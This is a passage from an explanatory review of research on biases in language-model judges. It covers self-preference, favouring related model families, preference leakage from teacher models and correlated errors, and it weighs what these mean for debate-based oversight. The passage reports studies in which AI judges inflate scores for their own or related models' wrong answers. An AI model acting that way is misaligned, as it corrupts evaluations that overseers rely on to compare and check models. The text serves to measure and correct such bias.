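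### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Even an answer key does not fully separate favouritism from other causes of error. A judge that failed to solve a problem will struggle to judge solutions to it. If it has to guess between two answers, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time, just as it would anyone else's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They start by splitting a judge's excess wins into two parts:

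bias = unearned credit − unrecognised merit

Unearned credit is the share of problems on which the judge's own answer is worse, multiplied by how often the judge picks it anyway. Unrecognised merit is the share on which its own answer is better, multiplied by how often the judge fails to pick it. In the invented case above, unearned credit is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 and unrecognised merit is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The difference is 0.08, which is the 8-point excess found earlier. The two errors can cancel out. If the judge had overlooked 12 of its own correct answers instead of 4, its bias would be zero, although it would still have picked 12 of its own wrong ones.

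The control measures how much of the unearned credit depends on who wrote the answer. It keeps the question and the better answer, replaces the judge's own worse answer with a worse answer from another model, and has the judge vote again. Suppose that in the invented case the judge picks the other model's wrong answer in 10 of the 20 problems. It picked its own wrong answer in 12, so only 2 of those 12 unearned wins depend on authorship. The other 10 reflect poor judgement on hard problems.

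Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured preference for the judge's own worse answers. The paper's introduction and conclusion make clear that 89.6% is the share removed, although the abstract can be read as if it were the share that remains. The results stayed statistically significant for 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task that the paper lists.

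The table shows some of these combinations. The third column gives the average probability that the judge picked its own worse answer. The last column shows how many points higher this was than the probability that it picked another model's worse answer.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Surplus over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
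| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The average reduction of 89.6% makes the remaining surplus look smaller than it is in the judges that do favour themselves. Some of the reductions in that average are above 100%, because the judge picked its own wrong answer less often than the other model's, and these offset the cases in which a large surplus remains. The surplus was most consistent in the Qwen2.5 models and tended to be greater in larger models. However, some of the individual figures are based on few examples, such as the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B, which used 20.

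A judge might also pick its own wrong answer because it still believes that answer. It has no such reason to pick a replacement that is wrong in a different way, so part of the surplus could reflect agreement with an answer rather than partiality towards a text. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by using only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge questions and programming, the surplus was about 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was zero or negative for the other eight judges. This is some of the best evidence that a few models do favour their own text, and that most of the models in this test did not.

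The negative results for news summaries are harder to interpret. There was no answer key, so GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse than a reference summary. A replacement only had to be judged worse than the same reference, so it could still be better than GPT-4's own summary. This is quite likely, because the replacements for GPT-4 came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The new test weakens the evidence from the original experiment but does not show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

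Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably remove the remaining bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they first wrote out their reasoning. With the control in place, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's surplus on mathematics from 9 to 19 points, but turned its 10-point surplus on the knowledge questions into a 5-point deficit.

### Bias under objective criteria

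Two other studies conclude that self-preference remains after they account for quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve judges to check answers against one criterion at a time. In two of their three datasets, a program can verify every criterion, for example that a text contains no commas or that a piece of code passes a certain test. The researchers counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

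On the programming tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B (an OpenAI model with downloadable weights) and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was slightly below 1 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-235B, although not by a clear margin. On the task of checking whether texts followed instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. A ratio of 20 is possible even if it rejected most of its own faulty code. This would happen, for example, if it wrongly passed 1% of the tests that other models had failed and 20% of those it had failed itself.

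Guessing, which Roytburg and colleagues' control is meant to rule out, cannot alone produce this result, because the ratio already compares the judge's failures with other models' failures. But the models fail different tests. GPT-5 mostly fails where mistakes are hard to spot, while weaker models also make obvious ones. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest programs and 15 in the next group. gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is not distinguishable from 1, but was higher in the easier groups. Difficulty therefore explains some of the bias, but apparently not most of GPT-5's.

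Their third dataset, which consists of medical conversations, provides a closer match to the control. They compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only criteria that both had failed. GPT-5 wrongly credited its own answers 1.30 times as often as those of gpt-oss-120B, and 1.46 times as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both ratios were clearly above 1. This result formally passes the control, but a majority vote of five models, not a program, decided which criteria an answer had failed.

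Neither comparison rules out the possibility that GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code and misreads it in the same way when it judges the code. Another model that failed the same test may have made a different mistake, which GPT-5 can detect. Requiring both models to have given the same wrong answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did in their additional check, would help to distinguish such a misunderstanding from favouritism. The distinction may not matter for ranking models, since GPT-5 gets undeserved credit either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because hiding the code's style would not correct a misunderstanding.

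Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two texts directly than when it assessed one at a time. This matters for debates because naming a winner is a direct comparison.

### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the confound by using only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

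Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For comparison, each model also judged pairs of equally good answers from two other models. The researchers designated one answer in each of these pairs in advance and counted how often the judge picked it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs and the designated answer in 43%, a difference of 31 percentage points.

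The difference was positive for eight models, negative for nine and close to zero for three. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 23 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured other models by 23 and 15 points respectively. Two of the eight positive results came from judges that did poorly even on easy comparisons. One of them, GLM-4.5-Air, picked the clearly better of two answers only 52% of the time, so its preference for itself is weak evidence of how a competent judge behaves.

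This design also handles guessing well, since a judge that guesses picks its own answer and a designated answer equally often. It controls less well for quality, because the two models that scored the answers gave scores more than 0.25 apart for just over half of them, so many of the pairs treated as equal probably were not. In a separate check on deliberately close cases, the method agreed with human experts 80% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

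The comparison pairs do not solve this problem. Either answer in such a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline mostly reflects how often the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes, and it contains no information about LongCat's answers. Suppose most judges like LongCat's style but the two scoring models undervalue it. LongCat would then look partial to itself for preferring its own answers, even though most other judges would prefer them too. Yang and colleagues could test this by having the other 19 models judge the same pairs that LongCat judged. Until they do, their results are weaker evidence of self-preference than the cases in which Roytburg and colleagues matched the wrong answers.

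A model's self-preference also varies from test to test, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. It was too generous to its own code in Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, but showed no clear bias on their medical criteria. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it favoured other models more than any other judge did. Researchers therefore cannot correct the scores in one of these studies by subtracting the self-preference estimated in another.

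### A gap of 73 points

Large raw gaps still appear in new work. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. The study took definitions of words from five English dictionaries and four language models, and the same four models judged 8,000 pairs without being told the source of either definition.

Guessing is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because it pulls win rates towards 50%. The judges picked the first definition 65.7% of the time, but this has the same effect if each definition comes first equally often. Quality remains a plausible explanation, since one model may write definitions that any reader would find clearer. The models' definitions were also shorter than the dictionaries', and all four judges may have preferred shorter ones. In either case, a judge would prefer its own definitions,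 but not because it wrote them.

Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same definitions can separate these causes. Suppose a model's definitions win 90% of the time when that model is the judge. If they win 85% with the other three judges, only about 5 points suggest partiality, but if they win 40%, about 50 points do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for medical answers. The dictionary judges agreed only moderately (0.357 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters), so a real bias is possible, but the 73.3 points alone do not measure it.

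### The same test in a debate

Debates need one more comparison, because a debater can argue well for a wrong answer. In the reading-comprehension debates of Khan and colleagues, the correct answer can be checked against the story. A researcher could collect debates in which the judge's own model defended the wrong answer, then have another model defend the same answer against the same opponent. If the judge sides with its own model more often, it may be biased towards that model, or the model may be more persuasive.

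A judge from a third model family, reading the same transcripts, would help to separate a judge's partiality towards its own model from that model's persuasiveness. Suppose the first judge votes for the wrong answer in 40% of the debates where its own model defends it and in 30% of those where the other model does. If the third-family judge's figures are 36% and 31%, then 5 points of the first judge's 10-point gap reflect persuasiveness and the other 5 suggest partiality. A motion such as the ban on private cars has no correct side, so nobody can pick out the debates a model should have lost. The two judges' votes on the same transcripts can still be compared, but the comparison depends on the third-family judge not being partial to either debater.

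## Do models favour text from their own family?

Family preference is a judge's partiality towards text from other models of the same developer or model line. Unlike self-preference, it can affect a judge that wrote neither of the texts it compares. If it is common, a judge from a third family is a safer choice than one from either debater's family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found such a bias after adjusting for quality, in the same regression they used for self-bias. All the evidence in this section comes from single answers, not debates.

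### Rows and columns

Awuni and colleagues tried to separate family preference from quality. They used four model families from 2024 with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 (Meta), Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), Gemma 2 (Google) and Yi 1.5 (01.AI). Models from each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. The four answers to each prompt form six pairs, and a judge from each family read every pair in both orders, for 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. No judge saw an answer it had written.

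A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over the two orders. P(j, c) is the average support that the judge from family j gave to answers from family c, over all prompts and opponents. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

P(j, c) = mean + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction

Every comparison splits one point between two answers, so the mean is 0.5 and the judge effect is zero. The candidate effect is the family's general strength, calculated as its average support from all four judges minus 0.5. The interaction is what remains, and when the judge and candidate are from the same family, it represents family preference.

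The sixteen values of P(j, c) form a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. We can look for favouritism in two ways. Comparing values within a row shows whether the Qwen judge, for example, gave more support to Qwen than to the other families. Comparing values within a column shows whether Qwen got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Column score | Own judge's average support for the other families | Row score |
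|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.501 | −0.004 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.486 | 0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.486 | 0.056 |

(Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their relatives equally when scored by column. Scored by row, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair, but this is misleading because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Qwen's support averaged 0.563 across all four judges, a candidate effect of +0.063, and the Qwen judge's support for it was 0.057 above that average. Yi's support averaged 0.440, a candidate effect of −0.060, and the Yi judge's support for it was also 0.057 above average.

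A row comparison sets answers of different quality against each other, so the candidate effect stays in the result. A column comparison uses the same answers throughout, so the candidate effect cancels out:

row score = 4/3 × (candidate effect + interaction)

column score = 4/3 × interaction

The factor of 4/3 appears because both effects sum to zero over the four families. If one family is above the average by some amount, the other three average a third of that amount below it, so the gap is 4/3 of the amount. For Qwen, the row score is 4/3 × (0.063 + 0.057) = 0.160, and for Yi it is 4/3 × (−0.060 + 0.057) = −0.004. The column score is 4/3 × 0.057 = 0.076 for both. Across the four families, the row scores correlated at 0.95 with answer quality, so they mostly measured how well each family wrote.

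### How solid is the 6.7-point lift?

On average, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a related judge than from an unrelated one. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, and the difference ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, though, the average difference fell to 3.7 points.

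The column score also has a small flaw. When the Qwen judge shifts support to Qwen, it takes that support from the other families, including Llama. This lowers the unrelated judges' average for Llama and makes the Llama judge look generous to Llama by comparison. If each judge adds a fixed amount to its relative's chances in a direct comparison and has no other preferences, the four column scores correspond to about 6.9 points for Gemma, 6.0 for Qwen, 6.0 for Yi and 1.3 for Llama. The evidence for favouritism in the Llama judge is therefore weak, although its column score is statistically significant.

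As a separate check on quality, two researchers compared 400 pairs by hand without knowing which models had written them. On 248 pairs where they agreed, a related judge raised the odds of support by about 45%. The figure was 47% after Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to the regression.

This is reassuring but less informative than it seems. All four judges read every pair, so the related judge and the other three saw answers of the same quality, and accounting for quality could hardly change the estimate. The check would be more informative if it showed which side people agreed with when a related judge disagreed with the other three. If people usually sided with the related judge, its extra support for the answer might reflect a better understanding of it.

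Familiarity may account for much of the advantage that judges give to related models. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that judges assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the first 400 characters of each answer. The typical probability was about 50% for a related model's answer and 25% for an unrelated model's. When they added this measure of likelihood to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. This means that having a related judge improved an answer's odds by about 12%, down from 35%.

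The 61% is not the share of the bias that familiarity causes. Shared training data could make a related model's answer both easier to predict and more likely to get a high rating from the judge, even if predictability had no influence on the verdict. To measure the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

### Reversals and changed winners

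The judges also named a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Random variation alone cannot produce a rate that high. A judge that picks one answer with probability p, regardless of order, would change its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs, roughly the rate expected if it ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time.

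A verdict that reverses when the order is swapped counts as half a win for each side, so order bias adds nothing to the lift. But order bias can hide family preference, because any preference in the reversed pairs is also cancelled. Among pairs where the judge chose the same text in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. This is not a better estimate of the bias, because these pairs are unusual and come disproportionately from the Qwen judge, which reversed its verdicts least often.

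Instability also affects how convincing each family's result is, because inconsistent verdicts pull every family's support towards 0.5, as guessing does. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, so some of Yi's column score could come from instability. Instability alone cannot explain Gemma's score, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma more than 0.5, while the other judges gave it less than 0.5 on average.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether this preference changes who wins by comparing different panels with a balanced one that had a judge from each family. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Family preference is probably not the only cause, because judges differ in other ways too. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. Still, a lift of 6.7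 points is large by the standards of model rankings. In a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with a model judge, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points, although a win rate on that leaderboard is not quite the same quantity as the lift.

### Families that show little preference

Column comparisons of other models give less consistent results. Pombal and colleagues published a grid for their medical conversations, using the same twelve models as judges and candidates. Each entry shows how many points out of 100 a judge overrated a model by, relative to a majority vote of five judges, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. They noted that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, particularly the small Gemma 3 4B.

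Gemma 3 4B's scores across all the judges suggest a different explanation, which is that many judges overrate its medical answers whether or not they are related to it. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but two Qwen judges overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9, and both Llama judges by just over 3. The two larger Gemma models also slightly underrated each other.

As a judge, however, Gemma 3 4B clearly favoured its family. It overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no other judge overrated either by more than 0.7. It was also the least accurate of the twelve judges on this material. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, underrated each other by 1.5 and 2.0 points, and the Llama judges showed no strong preference for their family. The majority vote included judges from all five families, so it may share some of their biases, which would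 make those biases look smaller.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how different judges rated the same model's written feedback on stories. Its 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave a Qwen model's feedback a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. The paper describes the preferences it found as rather small overall.

The same two judges can lean towards their own model families on one measure and against them on another. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents explained what parts of a neural network do, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored the explanations from 0 to 1. On description quality, the GPT judge scored the Gemini agent 0.12 higher than the GPT agent, and the Gemini judge scored it 0.09 higher, so each judge was slightly harder on its own family's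 agent than the other judge was. On task accuracy, both judges again ranked the Gemini agent first, but the GPT judge put it 0.12 ahead and the Gemini judge 0.23 ahead, which is the pattern partiality would produce. Some of the difference could be self-preference, since the GPT agent ran on the same model as the GPT judge.

*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate what users need, found a larger effect. On one part of the test, GPT-5.5 led by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, but by only 8.2 and 5.0 points with judges from two other developers.

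Grouping models by developer may also be too coarse, because models from one family can be trained to have different characters (dispositions and values). In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

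Like leniency, such a shift matters when a researcher compares scores from different judges or replaces a judge halfway through a study. Garg's result suggests that it can occur between models from the same family, so using only one developer's models does not guarantee a consistent standard of judgement.

### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Two models from different companies can be more alike than two from the same company, so it helps to measure their similarity directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure for this called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa:

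CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa calculates expected agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, while CAPA uses the two models' accuracies, because two good models will agree on many questions simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, or 1.3% of all questions. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracies, and a positive value means their mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

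The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. If one model divides its probability 60/40 between two options and another divides it 70/30, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Two nearly undecided models therefore don't count as complete opposites when one leans slightly to A and the other slightly to B.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA between 9 judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

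More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so accuracy could have explained why judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65, and remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

These judges had no answer key, so they may have accepted wrong answers because they would have given the same ones, not because they favoured a similar model's text. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this in their study of self-preference, but Goel and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that their results are correlations.

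The same could happen in a debate if the judge shares a debater's misconception. Goel and colleagues say the role of similarity in debate still needs study, which would require a way to measure similarity in free text.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces this overlap but does not remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. After adjusting for factors such as accuracy, having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to the overlap on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

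More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. Some pairs with no publicly known connection made almost identical errors. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This made models weaker than the judge look better than they were, especially those from the same developer. Models stronger than the judge looked worse than they were, because the judge marked them down where they were right and it was wrong. A strong debater faces the same risk with a weak judge, though in a debate it can explain its answer.

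### Models that learned from the judge

A judge can also be related to another company's model through training data. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing one, the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that were either the student's teacher or a model related to it. They use the term "preference leakage" for the bias that arises when the student picks up features of the teacher's writing and the judge rewards those features.

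The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The copies then answered questions from two standard benchmarks, and the judges compared the answers of two copies at a time.

The leakage score is a column comparison, because it holds the student fixed and changes the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and in 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, a gain of 20% relative to the average. Gemini's student wins 60% under Gemini and 40% under GPT-4o, so its relative gain is also 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two gains, here 20%. When the students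 are evenly matched, as in this example, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

| Teachers, which were also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The gaps are large whenever Gemini is one of the teachers and almost zero when it is not. If every judge favoured its own students, the last row should also show a large gap. Perhaps only Gemini strongly favours its own students, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judge so similarly that each rates the other's student as highly as its own. The score averages over both judges, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

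The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini teachers. The score was 23.6% when the teachers judged, 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers (GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they were older relatives (GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The 2.8% figure may understate the bias, because the older models are weaker judges and may have guessed more often. When the students taught a second generation of students, the score for that generation was still between 19% and 22% with the original teachers as judges.

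The leakage also depends on how the student learns from its teacher. The score of 23.6% was for students trained to imitate the teacher's answers. It was 5.2% for students trained only on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and slightly negative for models that just saw four of the teacher's answers in their prompt. Mixing other data into the training set reduced the leakage in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

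Some of the bias comes from the look and tone of the text. In a later test with Qwen students and a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove the teacher's style while keeping the content. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but for Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

Evidence from outside controlled experiments is limited. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on text from OpenAI models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. Three models are too few to establish a bias, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

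Preference leakage makes it harder to find an unrelated judge for a debate. Developers rarely disclose which models' text they trained on, so a judge from a third company may still have generated training data for one of the debaters. Comparing several judges' verdicts on the same transcripts can reveal this bias even without training records.

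## Must a judge know who wrote an argument in order to favour it?

Hiding the debaters' names prevents bias only if the judge is reacting to the names. A judge could also recognise its own text from the wording. Or it could give higher marks to any text it finds familiar, meaning easy to predict word by word, in which case it would also favour familiar text by other authors.

| Explanation | If researchers hide the names | If they swap the names | If they disguise the judge's wording | If another model writes equally predictable text |
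|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own text | Bias remains | Little change | Bias shrinks | No bonus for that text |
| The judge favours familiar text | Bias remains | No change | Bias shrinks if the text becomes harder to predict | The same bonus |
| The judge reacts to a stated name | Bias disappears | Bias moves to the other text | No change | No bonus |

More than one explanation can apply to the same judge. Most of the evidence comes from single answers, though one experiment tested debates between models and another tested simulated medical consultations.

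### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the familiarity explanation. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, in which people had voted between two models' answers. Eight models judged pairs that included their own answers, and the researchers compared two rates:

bias = how often the judge picks its own answer when people preferred it − how often it picks the other answer when people preferred that one

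GPT-4 had the largest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.5%), a gap of 52 percentage points.

Some of this gap could arise without any bias. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people voted for the better answer 90% of the time. They would prefer the other answer in 180 pairs, and they would be wrong in 90 of these. A judge that always chose the better answer would agree with them in 50% of those 180 pairs and in 99% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4, a gap of 49 points.

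The second part of the study looked at perplexity, a measure of how hard a model finds a text to predict:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability that the model gives to each token)

A text's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge gives its tokens, so a mean of 50% gives a perplexity of 2 and a mean of 25% gives 4. Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's. People are a useful baseline because predictable text may also be clearer. Four of the six models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. In those four, the preference was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, as we would expect if judges favour text because it is familiar.

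The analysis did not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because its developer does not reveal the necessary probabilities. One of GPT-4's choices suggests another cause. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave one, and people preferred that answer. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which first explained that it could not see the objects around the user. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favours answers that follow its own policies, which could happen even if it did not find the words particularly predictable.

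Awuni and colleagues later tested whether familiarity explains family preference by adding likelihood to their regression. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read text without being told who wrote it. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading those of the other four. In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

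Familiarity does not seem to explain everything, however. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, judges still wrongly passed their own code 1.48 times as often as other models' code, although the ratio for medical answers was only 1.03. A judge's own text may still be the most predictable within that quarter, so this comparison does not fully remove the effect of familiarity.

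### Can models recognise their own text?

Most models are bad at recognising their own writing when asked directly. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote 2,000 texts of about 100 or 500 words. Each model then read the texts one at a time and said whether it had written them. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, though always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, barely better than guessing.

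At least 94% of the models' guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated these two families with high-quality text, so the guesses partly reflect reputation.

Recognition might be easier when a judge can compare two texts, as it does when picking the winner of a debate. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with reading-comprehension questions. Five models each chose an answer and gave a short reason. Each model then judged its own answers against other models' and, in a separate prompt, said which of the two it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, claiming to have written an answer correlated with preferring it (0.63).

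The correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models asked to find their own text picked the answer they thought best. If Mahbub and Feng's judges did the same, their preference would determine which text they claimed as their own, and the correlation would appear even if they could not recognise their own writing.

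### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng therefore altered the texts. In the first test, another model replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table shows the results for four more judges.

| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer, original | After two synonyms | Identifies its own text, original | After two synonyms |
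|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement was modest, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Lower quality in the altered answers probably does not explain the change, because human raters saw no difference between the original and altered answers, and the judges' choices changed much less when the altered answer was another model's.

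The test does not separate recognition from familiarity, since an unexpected synonym also makes a text harder to predict. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods that detect machine-written text by measuring how small changes affect its perplexity. Mistral Small's result is particularly hard to explain by recognition, because it improved the most of the four models although it rarely identified its own text even before the change.

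Disguising text can also make a judge less likely to choose its own correct answers. Across all pairs with exactly one correct answer, six of nine judges became more accurate after the synonym swaps, but DeepSeek-V3 became slightly less accurate.

Changing the style of computer programs helped too. A model rewrote faulty code by two Llama judges in a different style without changing its output. Each judge then compared its rewritten code with correct code from six other models. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations and stayed the same in four. When the correct code came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, although it identified its own code only about 14% of the time both before and after the rewrite. The samples were small, but this result also suggests that style can affect a verdict even when the judge can't identify its own text.

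The third alteration made the bias worse. The judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying their own text. If they favoured their own style or predictable wording, the paraphrasing should have helped the rival.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, meaning that once the difference in style was gone, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Shared belief would also explain why recognition improved, because a judge can guess that the answer it agrees with is its own. The paraphrases might also have lost some details that supported the rival's answer, which would have a similar effect.

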